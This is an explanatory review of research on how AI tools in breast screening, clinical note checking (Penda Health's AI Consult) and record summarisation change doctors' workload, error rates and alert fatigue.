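When AI replaces one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, radiologists do half as many first reads. The total change in their workload also depends on how often the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree, because a person has to settle each disagreement.

Sossavi and colleagues include a 2023 simulation by Marinovich and colleagues, based on 108,970 examinations in Western Australia. At one threshold, the share of mammograms going to arbitration rose from about 5% to about 20%, a relative increase of 305%. At a more specific threshold, it rose to about 10%, a relative increase of 113%.

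Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader may simply move work to arbitration. Whether that happened here depends on how the work is counted. Before the change, 100 women needed 200 first reads and about 5 arbitrations, compared with 100 first reads and about 20 arbitrations at the first threshold. If each arbitration counts as one read, the total still fell by about 41%.

If a panel arbitrates, AI can add to radiologists' work overall. Under the Norwegian time allowances, each arbitration takes 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time, so for every 1,000 women the AI would save about 17 hours of first reads but add about 31 hours of arbitration. At the more specific threshold, it would add only about 10 hours of arbitration and so save time overall. If a single arbitrator took two minutes, as can happen in Aberdeen, the AI would save time even at the first threshold, because the extra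 arbitration would take only 5 hours.

The simulation probably undercounts both cancers and call-backs. The women had been screened years earlier, so when the AI alone flagged a mammogram, nobody could call the woman back to find out whether the AI was right. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work by Marinovich's group that found this bias in reconstructed arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, where radiologists arbitrated live, arbitration fell by 21% when AI replaced a reader. Replacing a reader with AI can therefore sharply increase arbitration, but doesn't always do so.

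In a Danish simulation of 257,671 examinations, the AI threshold that limited the increase in arbitration also lowered cancer detection. When the threshold was matched to a radiologist's sensitivity, arbitration rose by 78% and the share of women called back rose from 2.7% to 3.4%. When it was matched to a radiologist's specificity, arbitration rose by 38% and the call-back rate stayed the same, but detection fell to 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, from 5.7 under ordinary double reading.

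The result was worse still in a German simulation that had no arbitration and assumed a call-back whenever either the radiologist or the AI flagged a mammogram. Call-backs rose by 90%, from 2,390 to 4,551, while the number of cancers found stayed at 115. That increase is an upper limit, since in practice a consensus meeting would have rejected many of those call-backs, though only after reviewing them.

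### Sorting mammograms before deciding who reads them

The GEMINI study also used its data to model an arrangement in which one person reads each mammogram. If that reader and the AI both clear it, no second person reads it. If they disagree, the usual second reader reads it, so a disagreement with the AI adds one ordinary read instead of an arbitration.

In this model, human reads fell by 37% and call-backs fell by 12.2%, from about 4.5% of women to 3.9%. The service would still have found every cancer that ordinary reading had found. Call-backs fell because mammograms cleared by both the first reader and the AI no longer went to a second reader, who sometimes sees something suspicious in them. In Aberdeen, none of the call-backs avoided this way would have led to a cancer diagnosis.

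A second version also skipped the second reader when the first reader and the AI both flagged the mammogram as suspicious. With the AI's threshold set for higher specificity, it cut reads by 44% and call-backs by 5.8%, but missed one cancer. The researchers' preferred arrangement combined the first version with the live panel. It found 10.4% more cancers than ordinary reading with almost the same number of call-backs, because it avoided about as many as it added. It saved 31% of reads with one person on the panel, 25% with two and 19% with three.

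Nobody has yet seen how readers in Aberdeen would behave under these arrangements. A reader who knows that no colleague will check a mammogram might take longer over it, or call back more women to be safe. About a tenth of the mammograms fell outside the AI's intended use, and it could not read them. Two people would still have to read those, which would lower the 37% saving to about 33% across all the women.

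The MASAI trial in Sweden tested sorting with real readers and is the strongest evidence that AI can reduce the work. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on mammograms scored 8 or more.

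According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while doing 44.2% less screen-reading. That reduction is about what one would expect from the design, because if a tenth of mammograms score 10, each mammogram gets an average of 1.1 reads instead of 2.

AI probably increased call-backs slightly. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim call-back rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. For the whole trial, detected cancers rose by 29% with AI and the share of call-backs that turned out to be cancer (the PPV) rose by 19%, which implies about 8% more call-backs. The extra call-backs seem to have been mostly for real cancers.

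A service that drops a reader might still miss cancers that appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group's result met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

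In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancer, raised no more false alarms and did much less reading. The trial can't separate the effects of the AI's sorting from those of its marks, but the sorting may well have reduced the reading while the marks helped radiologists find the extra cancers. The trial tested one product in one part of Sweden, though routine use in Denmark's capital region has had similar results. De Vries and colleagues note that reading workload there fell by 33.5% and call-backs by 20.5%.

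### A German programme that kept both readers

The PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert, which the makers called a safety net, prompted the radiologist to look again.

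Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. There were 37.4 call-backs per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, and 112.7 consensus meetings per 1,000 with AI and 111.1 without. Neither the difference in call-backs nor the difference in consensus meetings was statistically significant. The AI therefore helped find more cancer without noticeably adding to call-backs or consensus meetings, but it did not remove any first reads, because two radiologists still read every mammogram.

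These figures rely on a large statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and some used it for mammograms tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had more call-backs, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. The results held when the researchers tested their method in several ways, but PRAIM is weaker evidence on call-backs than a randomised trial would be.

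The safety net produced about 11 alerts for each cancer diagnosed, compared with 122 reviews for each cancer found by the extra reader in Aberdeen. Radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 alerts, on fewer than 1% of mammograms, and these led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The developers had tuned the alert for high specificity. The comparison makes the German system look better than it is, because its alert came after one radiologist had cleared the mammogram, and the second reader might have caught some of those 204 cancers anyway. In Aberdeen, the whole human process had finished before the AI review. Even so, the German result suggests that a second look need not involve many false flags.

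PRAIM also recorded reading times. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Sossavi and colleagues present this as a 43% fall in reading time, but Eisemann and colleagues measured time only in the AI group, so the figure compares easy mammograms with harder ones. Radiologists would presumably read the easy ones faster without AI too. The study's much-quoted 56.7% cut in workload is hypothetical because it assumes that no radiologist reads the mammograms tagged normal. In the study, radiologists did read them and found 20 cancers among those in the AI group.

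### What half the first reads are worth in a working week

Even a 50% cut in first reads would save breast radiologists in Norway less than 5% of their working time. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 of the country's breast centres, where 95 radiologists filled the equivalent of 70.7 full-time posts. First reads took up 6.5 of those posts, or 9% of the radiologists' working time. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save half of that, about 3.3 posts. Each full-time radiologist would gain a little over an hour and a half in a 35-hour week.

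The saving is small because first reads take up little of these radiologists' time. They also examine women who have symptoms, and screening itself includes arbitration and call-backs. Screening took 22% of their working time, and first reads took less than half of that. The share of working time spent on first reads ranged from 5% to 21% across centres, so some would save several times as much as others. A service whose radiologists mainly read screening mammograms would save more than any of these centres.

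MASAI's 44% reduction in screen-reading and Norway's saving of about 4% of a radiologist's week can both be true, because they are shares of different totals. The second figure is more relevant to a hospital that expects AI to solve a shortage of breast radiologists. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI may be better detection.

### What decides whether the work rises or falls

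The change in radiologists' time for each woman screened is roughly

extra arbitrations × time per arbitration + extra call-backs × time per call-back − first reads removed × time per read

If AI replaces one reader for everyone, it saves one minute of reading time per woman, based on the Norwegian time allowances. Either eight more arbitrations per 100 women or one more call-back per 60 women would cancel that saving. In Norway, that increase in call-backs would raise the rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that at a rate of 5.5%, call-backs would require 4.6 more full-time posts than they do now, while the AI would save only 3.3.

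Whether AI can save work depends on its role. An AI used as an extra reader removes no first reads, so it adds work or leaves the workload unchanged unless it reduces call-backs or speeds up the other readers. The same is true of AI that marks areas on the screen. AI that replaces a reader or sorts mammograms does remove reads, and its threshold then largely determines how much of the saving remains. In MASAI, there were about 0.9 fewer reads per woman, and the extra call-backs would have used up only about a tenth of the time saved.

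A threshold that works at first may stop working later. In Aberdeen, the AI recommended calling back 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. The vendor had advised recalibrating the AI before the study began, but the researchers did not have time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's system at 12 British sites, where the mammograms differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. If a service had already given up its second reader, such a change would quickly send more mammograms to arbitration.

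## Language models that check notes and summarise records

A breast-screening service can change the score at which its software flags a mammogram, but a language model that checks a doctor's notes usually has no such score. How readily it flags a problem depends on the instructions and worked examples in its prompt.

Possible flags are also harder to count in medical notes than on head CTs. A head CT either shows a bleed or does not, and senior radiologists can usually tell which, but every note leaves something out. A note about a sore throat might not mention the patient's travels, vaccinations, sexual history or family illnesses. Any of these could matter for some patient, so a checker told to report everything missing could flag them all and still find more.

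Sensitivity and specificity mean little here until someone decides which gaps and errors count, and doctors often disagree about that. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had pairs of doctors judge the same 1,387 clinic visits. The doctors' agreement on whether a visit contained a clinically meaningful error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

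### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

The visits took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice instead of a medical degree. Penda built a checker called AI Consult for them. The first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

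The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a part of the record (the main complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs) and moves to another field, the software sends the record as it stands to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change their decision.

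Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first it planned to run the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. When checks ran earlier in testing, closing a red pop-up set off another check of a section the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red pop-up, so engineers removed that trigger. Until Penda added the green tick, clinicians also lost time when no flag appeared, because they waited in case one was on its way.

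The prompts define what each colour means. For clinical notes, red means a serious omission or contradiction, such as "no fever" beside a recorded temperature of 40 °C. Short sample cases show the model how to apply the definitions. Penda used them, for instance, to make sure missing vital signs would produce a red alert.

In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. Korom and colleagues write that it was "not unreasonable" to want the missing details, but recording them all would have changed the clinics' way of working too much. Penda therefore rewrote the prompt for notes to describe a "dialed-up threshold". The new wording told the model not to give a red alert over tangential gaps, such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat, and to accept "headache for 3 days" as an adequate description. After clinicians complained, Penda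 also stopped the model from requesting tests that the clinics could not do.

Other parts of the prompts set a low threshold for alerts. If a patient with a cough has a blood test that shows anaemia and the clinician diagnoses only bronchitis, the tool must show a red alert until the clinician adds anaemia. In one published example, an alert of this kind led a clinician to add iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses of a two-year-old who had come in with vomiting.

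A prompt lets a clinic choose a separate threshold for each kind of omission, which a single number cannot do. But nobody can tell from the wording how many flags a prompt will produce. Penda had to test its prompts with working clinicians, and a different language model might respond differently to the same words.

### Fewer errors and longer visits

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, report on 39,849 visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

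A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Some flags concerned urgent dangers. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit for which the software, running silently, had logged several red alerts. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, but the study was too small to tell whether a difference of that size was real.

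Visits took a median of 16.43 minutes of the clinician's time with the tool, compared with 13.01 minutes without it. If the average visit also grew by 3.4 minutes, the tool would add 57 hours of clinicians' time over 1,000 visits, or about an hour for each diagnostic error avoided. That hour would also avoid about 1.3 treatment errors.

Most of the difference in visit length was in visits with many checks. When the software ran only a few, visits in the two groups took about the same time. Clinicians may well have spent the extra minutes responding to flags, but the pattern does not prove it. Every change to the record sets off a new check, so a slow visit with many revisions would have more checks anyway. GPT-4o returned between seven and eight responses per visit on average, including the green ones.

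The notes also grew longer. By the end of the study, the median length was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. One clinician complained that the tool "takes much time because it requires adequate documentation". Another got red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting up everything taken by mouth. A third said that the advice kept changing. This can easily happen when each correction sends the record back to the model, which may then flag a different gap.

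Clinicians in the AI group nevertheless received fewer red alerts as the weeks passed. The share of their visits in which the first check of any section came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. A note checker flags things that clinicians control, so its review load can shrink as they learn, whereas a radiologist using a bleed detector cannot change how many patients have a bleed.

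The clinicians may have partly learned how to satisfy GPT-4o. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors' ratings showed 13%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could arise because the clinicians were already writing for a language model.

The doctors' ratings also show how well the colours indicated errors. The table gives the share of visits in which doctors found a meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the model gave (or would have given) that part of the visit.

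| | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Red ratings were associated with more errors than green ones in every category except the choice of tests, where the colour was uninformative. But the doctors found no meaningful error in over half of the diagnoses left in red, so the positive predictive value (PPV) was 46%. The true figure is hard to know because the doctors agreed so little with each other.

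### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult again at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. A panel of six Kenyan family doctors decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. This could mean coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering from a mistake such as a missed diagnosis.

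Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The panel found that clinicians with the tool wrote more complete notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

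The panel also examined 1,000 of the model's red-alert outputs. It judged 49.4% of them definitely safe and appropriate, another 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28.4% of cases.

Clinicians may have set aside good advice, as the panel's verdict suggests, but advice can be safe and appropriate without being worth an interruption. A suggestion to record one more detail of the history could earn the top rating and make no difference to the patient. The panel also judged from written records, with no patients waiting. The 92% figure is therefore not a PPV, and it doesn't measure how many of the alerts concerned something that would have harmed a patient.

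### Why one study found much longer visits

The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but Agweyu and colleagues describe the AI consultations as slightly longer. The middle half of consultations ran from 8 to 17 minutes with AI and from 7 to 17 without it, and a statistical test indicated that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They estimate the difference at between zero and one minute, far below the 3.4 minutes in the earlier study.

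Clinicians in the earlier study were under more pressure to act on the flags. During its first month, those with AI Consult left red alerts unresolved in about as many visits as those without it, between 35% and 40%. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The fall in treatment errors was 4% before this campaign, which could have been chance, and 13% during it. The later trial offered clinicians no extra incentive to use the tool, and clinicians who act on fewer flags need less time.

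Differences in measurement probably also contributed. Without AI, the median time was 13 minutes in one study and 11 in the other, at nearly the same clinics, so the two studies may have timed different parts of the visit or included different kinds of patients. Neither time comparison seems to adjust for differences between clinics. One busy clinic supplied 23% of the trial's AI patients but only 9% of those without AI, so unusually short or long visits there could hide or exaggerate a difference.

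Earlier use of AI Consult may also have affected the trial's comparison group. Enrolment began four days after the earlier study ended. If some clinicians without AI Consult in the trial had used it in the months before, they may have kept the habit of writing fuller notes, which would have made their visits longer than those of clinicians who had never used it.

The campaign seems the most likely main reason, although nobody has tested this directly. If it is, a clinic should not expect to get both the first study's error reduction and the second study's short visits, because they came from different ways of using the same tool.

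### Flags on gaps that clinicians consider inessential

The trouble Penda had early on with patient histories also arises with other prompts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to identify which chatbot answers to patients' medical questions were incomplete. They used two sets of answers, one of 540 and one of 1,281. Clinicians had already listed what the answers left out or what they should contain.

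The models could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Excluding one setting in which the test was circular, their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold that caught 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had chosen which ones to review at random.

Depending on the method, between 50% and 81% of the false flags pointed to real omissions that clinicians considered optional in an answer that was already safe. The share was highest when the model used a checklist written for the specific question. A longer checklist gives a model more chances to find something missing.

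Although the models flagged answers readily, they also passed incomplete ones, and in about half to three quarters of those they showed no sign of having detected the gap that worried the clinician. Even when model and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only about a quarter of cases. For example, the clinician noted that an answer about weightlifting in pregnancy lacked a warning about weights falling on the abdomen. The model instead flagged missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A doctor checking that flag would have spent time on it without being alerted to the danger the clinician saw.

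DeLucia and colleagues then added worked examples to the prompts, with an instruction to search actively for missing information. With one scoring method, this raised the sensitivity of Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, from 27% to 68% on the larger set. Its reported figures imply that false flags rose from roughly 25 to 140, among about 295 complete answers. The AUC stayed almost the same, at 0.65 before and 0.64 after. The new prompt had made the model quicker to flag and no better at choosing what to flag, just as a lower numerical threshold would have done. (In one case examples did help. With a cruder three-point scale, the same model's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63.)

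A checker might do better on doctors' notes than on answers to patients, because notes include tests and a diagnosis that it can compare. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because a language model sorted the errors into types. The best of the three models, GPT-5 Mini, dates from August 2025, and newer ones may come closer to clinicians' judgement. But they would have to learn which gaps clinicians accept, and more medical knowledge alone may not be enough for that. OpenBioLLM, which had extra medical training, did no better than guessing or only slightly better.

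### Telling a model how bad a miss is

A hospital might try to avoid this problem by stating in the prompt how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, for instance 20 times as bad. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether models respond correctly to such a statement. They used four models that anyone can download, two Qwen and two Llama. For each of 768 patients, the models read eight facts, such as age and blood glucose, and answered whether the risk of diabetes was high or low.

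When the prompt didn't say how serious each kind of error was, all four models tended to answer "high", although nobody had asked for a low threshold. They caught between 88% and 98% of the patients with diabetes but also flagged between 51% and 72% of those without it. The largest model had a sensitivity of 93% and wrongly flagged 53%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had diabetes, those rates would give 93 true flags and 477 false ones. If a hospital's prompt doesn't say how to weigh missed cases against false flags, the model's output will still reflect some balance between them, and the hospital may find out what it is only by counting the errors.

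Liu, Ding and colleagues then stated the costs of misses and false alarms in 11 ratios and three wordings. A model that follows the rule should move towards "high" as misses become more costly and towards "low" as false alarms do. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the main test of this. Both were larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers paraphrased the sentence. With one paraphrase, the larger Qwen model moved towards "low" as the stated cost of a miss rose. Several models seemed to react to the size of the number, whichever error it described.

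The models had the information they needed. The researchers could use the models' internal activity to predict the patient's risk about as accurately as standard statistical methods do. They could also use it to identify which error the prompt had called worse. But the models mostly failed to combine the risk and the prompt's preference in their answers.

These models are fairly old and gave one-word answers without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to the best current ones. But it does suggest that a hospital should test a stated cost ratio before relying on it. Penda instead described particular omissions and gave examples of each colour, which is simpler for the model to apply and gives clinicians something they can read and dispute.

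### What a summary leaves out

Developers of tools that summarise records face the same choice about what to include. François Grolleau, who led a study of AI-written hospital summaries, told Stanford (2026) that records hold "just too much for any human to process". A summary helps only by leaving most of that out. If developers instruct the model to include anything that might matter, the summary gets longer and the doctor has more to check.

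Language models seem to trail doctors more in choosing what to include in a note than in making it complete. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, clinicians scored notes written to hand a patient over from the emergency department to another team. For completeness, the AI notes scored 4.00 out of 5 and the doctors' notes 4.16. The gap was wider for curation, the selection of what belongs in the note, where the AI notes scored 4.24 and the doctors' notes 4.76. The AI notes were also less readable.

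Doctors still worry more about omissions than about clutter or invented facts. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians on summaries built into their record system. Most were favourable. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. However, one summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was recorded as moderate, an error that could affect treatment.

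Omissions from a summary take much longer to find than errors in what it says. A doctor can check a line in the summary by opening the note it came from, but to find out whether something is missing, the doctor has to read the record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Doctors are therefore likely either to lose most of the time they gained or to accept that they will miss some omissions. Developers who worry about those omissions have a reason to make summaries longer.

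### Whether correcting drafts uses up the time saved

Grolleau's study tested AI drafts of the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the tool wrote the drafts overnight, linked every statement to its source note and emailed them to the doctors on one ward at Stanford. The doctors could use, edit or ignore them. Over ten weeks and 384 discharges, they used AI text in 57% of their final notes.

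The doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 of the unedited drafts. They saw no potential for harm in 88 and thought one was likely to cause moderate harm. The most common fault was missing information, in 25% of the drafts, followed by factual mistakes, in 20%. Only 2% contained something made up. The model could not have included many of the missing details, because the events happened after the overnight draft or the results were stored outside the notes it could read.

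In a pilot of a tool that drafts summaries, five of seven doctors reduced their median writing time, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, but the overall saving was not statistically significant. The doctors' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thirds of the doctors felt that the tool saved them time, and they valued the mental relief more than the faster typing. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one from scratch, even if it takes nearly as long. But the pilot had only 11 doctors and no comparison group, so other changes on the ward could have affected their scores. The researchers also warn that the benefit could disappear if a hospital responds by giving its doctors more patients.

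*AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, October 2026) makes the stronger claim that clinicians spend the time they save on correcting the software's mistakes. Its primary source is a systematic review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging. Yesil supports the claim about time with only one of those studies, on brain MRI. In that study, AI help cut the initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but radiologists spent longer editing the drafted impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Yesil does not give the added editing time, so it is unclear whether it exceeded the eight seconds saved.

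Other results in the review point to a smaller burden. In a large chest X-ray study, radiologists accepted 70.5% of AI-written reports without changes, compared with 73.3% of human-written reports. At those rates, radiologists would need to correct about three more reports in every hundred if AI wrote them. These results are uncertain because the reviewers judged none of the 101 studies to have a low risk of bias.

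Some evidence on hospital summaries points the other way. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of 100 admissions, physicians revised hospital course summaries until they met a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians, although the AI versions contained more invented statements. But the study compared editing an AI's draft with editing a colleague's. For a doctor who would otherwise write the summary alone, the Stanford pilot suggests that reading, checking and correcting a draft takes about as long as writing one.

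### AI text that later software reads

Once a doctor signs an AI-written summary, it becomes part of the record, and other software may draw on it for the next summary. To test the effect of this reuse, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted AI-written summaries of the preceding notes into the records of 300 hospital admissions, until these summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. The records came from a database older than today's language models. A second language model then wrote the hospital course from the lengthened record. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same amount of copied notes or standard template text.

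Adding AI summaries to a record made the summaries that models later wrote from it somewhat worse. When the added summaries made up half of the record, the new hospital course was rated almost half a point less accurate on a five-point scale than with the same amount of copied or template text. The effect was modest, about half the ordinary variation between runs of the same model, but a text-similarity measure fell for all seven models that read the records. Length alone did little harm, and machine wording did not matter, since copied notes that a model had reworded had no measurable effect. The problem therefore seems to be what the summaries contained.

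The second experiment is more relevant to flags. The researchers added an unsupported diagnosis to each record, worded as an open possibility, and checked whether the next summary included it. The main model carried over 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often occur with the patient's illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. It almost always presented them as possibilities rather than facts. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would not notice it.

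A cautious tool that mentions every conceivable diagnosis could in this way create work for later readers as well as for the first doctor who reads its output, because each of them has to consider the possibility again. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci added the diagnoses deliberately, so their rates measure how readily such a suggestion passes from one document to the next, not how often AI tools write one. Gurgenci, a clinician, reviewed 24 of the cases and thought that only 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 passed into the later summary, and Gurgenci expected five of the seven to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

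## How frequent false alerts weaken the doctor's check

When a tool raises more flags, doctors have less time to check each one, and after seeing many false flags they may stop expecting flags to be real. Doctors can therefore recognise fewer real findings even when the tool flags more of them. The calculations so far mostly leave out these effects, because they treat a doctor's check as a fixed amount of work that always gives the right answer.

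### Why a longer list gets weaker checks

In the example with 10,000 cases, the detector raised 1,194 flags at 90% sensitivity and 4,366 at 99%. Suppose a department has about 24 and a half hours of staff time to review the flags and can't add more. That allows 1 minute 14 seconds per flag at the lower setting and about 20 seconds at the higher one. Twenty seconds may be enough for an obvious calcium deposit, but a doctor who has to compare several slices or open an earlier scan will probably need longer.

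Real findings also become rarer among the flags, from one in 13 at the lower setting to one in 44 at the higher. A doctor who has just dismissed 40 flags as harmless may check the next one less carefully.

Even a doctor whose attention never slipped would dismiss more real findings. Suppose a flagged patch has an appearance that is three times as common among real findings as among false flags. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is real is about 20% at the lower setting but only 6.5% at the higher one. A doctor who orders another scan whenever the chance is above 10% would investigate the patch in the first case and dismiss it in the second, although the patient is the same. (Seeing the tool's score would help, because a patient flagged at both settings has a higher score than the patients flagged only at the more sensitive one.)

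Some people respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right, which psychologists call probability matching. If one alert in ten is real, a nurse with this habit acts on about one in ten. That works well if the nurse can tell which one is real, but a nurse who chose at random would act on only about a tenth of the real alerts.

Research on prescribing alerts partly supports the idea that attention falls as alerts multiply. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they received more of them per patient visit. However, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found inconsistent links between the number of alerts and how often clinicians accept them.

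On workload more generally, *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites several studies that support workload limits as a way to reduce medical errors. They found conflicting evidence on whether AI makes radiologists more or less exhausted. In a Chinese survey of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9% of those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who did not, and burnout was more common with heavier use. In another Chinese survey, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. Neither survey can show whether AI caused the difference.

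### Ignoring the tool and following it

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts among people who receive many, most of them unhelpful. A doctor with alert fatigue may dismiss a correct flag. Doctors may also accept a wrong flag because of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

One explanation of alert fatigue is that frequent alerts push clinicians from careful analysis towards quick rules of thumb. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes this theory and a British study that fits it. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study relied on nurses' own ratings of their vigilance, and a hard shift could cause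 both more alerts and more tiredness. Newton et al. (2026) interviewed hospital staff and concluded that alert fatigue varies in degree with the design of the alerts, as well as with workplace culture, the time of day and even a clinician's mood.

Alert fatigue is most likely when alerts come often, are usually wrong and take one click to dismiss. Automation bias is more likely when a tool is usually right or sounds convincing, and when checking its answer takes much longer than accepting it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

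The same tool can encourage both errors. In the Danish head-CT study, only 21% of the detector's flags were correct, but 578 of the 586 scans it left unflagged (98.6%) were clear. A radiologist who learned from this experience would come to doubt the flags and relax about the unflagged scans, so the 55 bleeds that the tool flagged and the 8 that it missed could all get less scrutiny. The radiologist would also give the tool too much credit for the clear scans, because 92.5% of all scans had no bleed.

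### What an override rate measures

Most of the evidence on alert fatigue comes from prescribing alerts, because the software records each time a doctor overrides one. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites work by Phansalkar and colleagues, who found that doctors in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90% and warns that overriding can become automatic.

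These rates are alarming only if many of the overridden alerts were right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists several harmless reasons for an override. The alert may repeat an earlier one, arrive at the wrong moment or concern an exception the doctor already knows about. An override can also be right even when the alert is correct, if the doctor has weighed the risk and decided that the patient needs the drug anyway.

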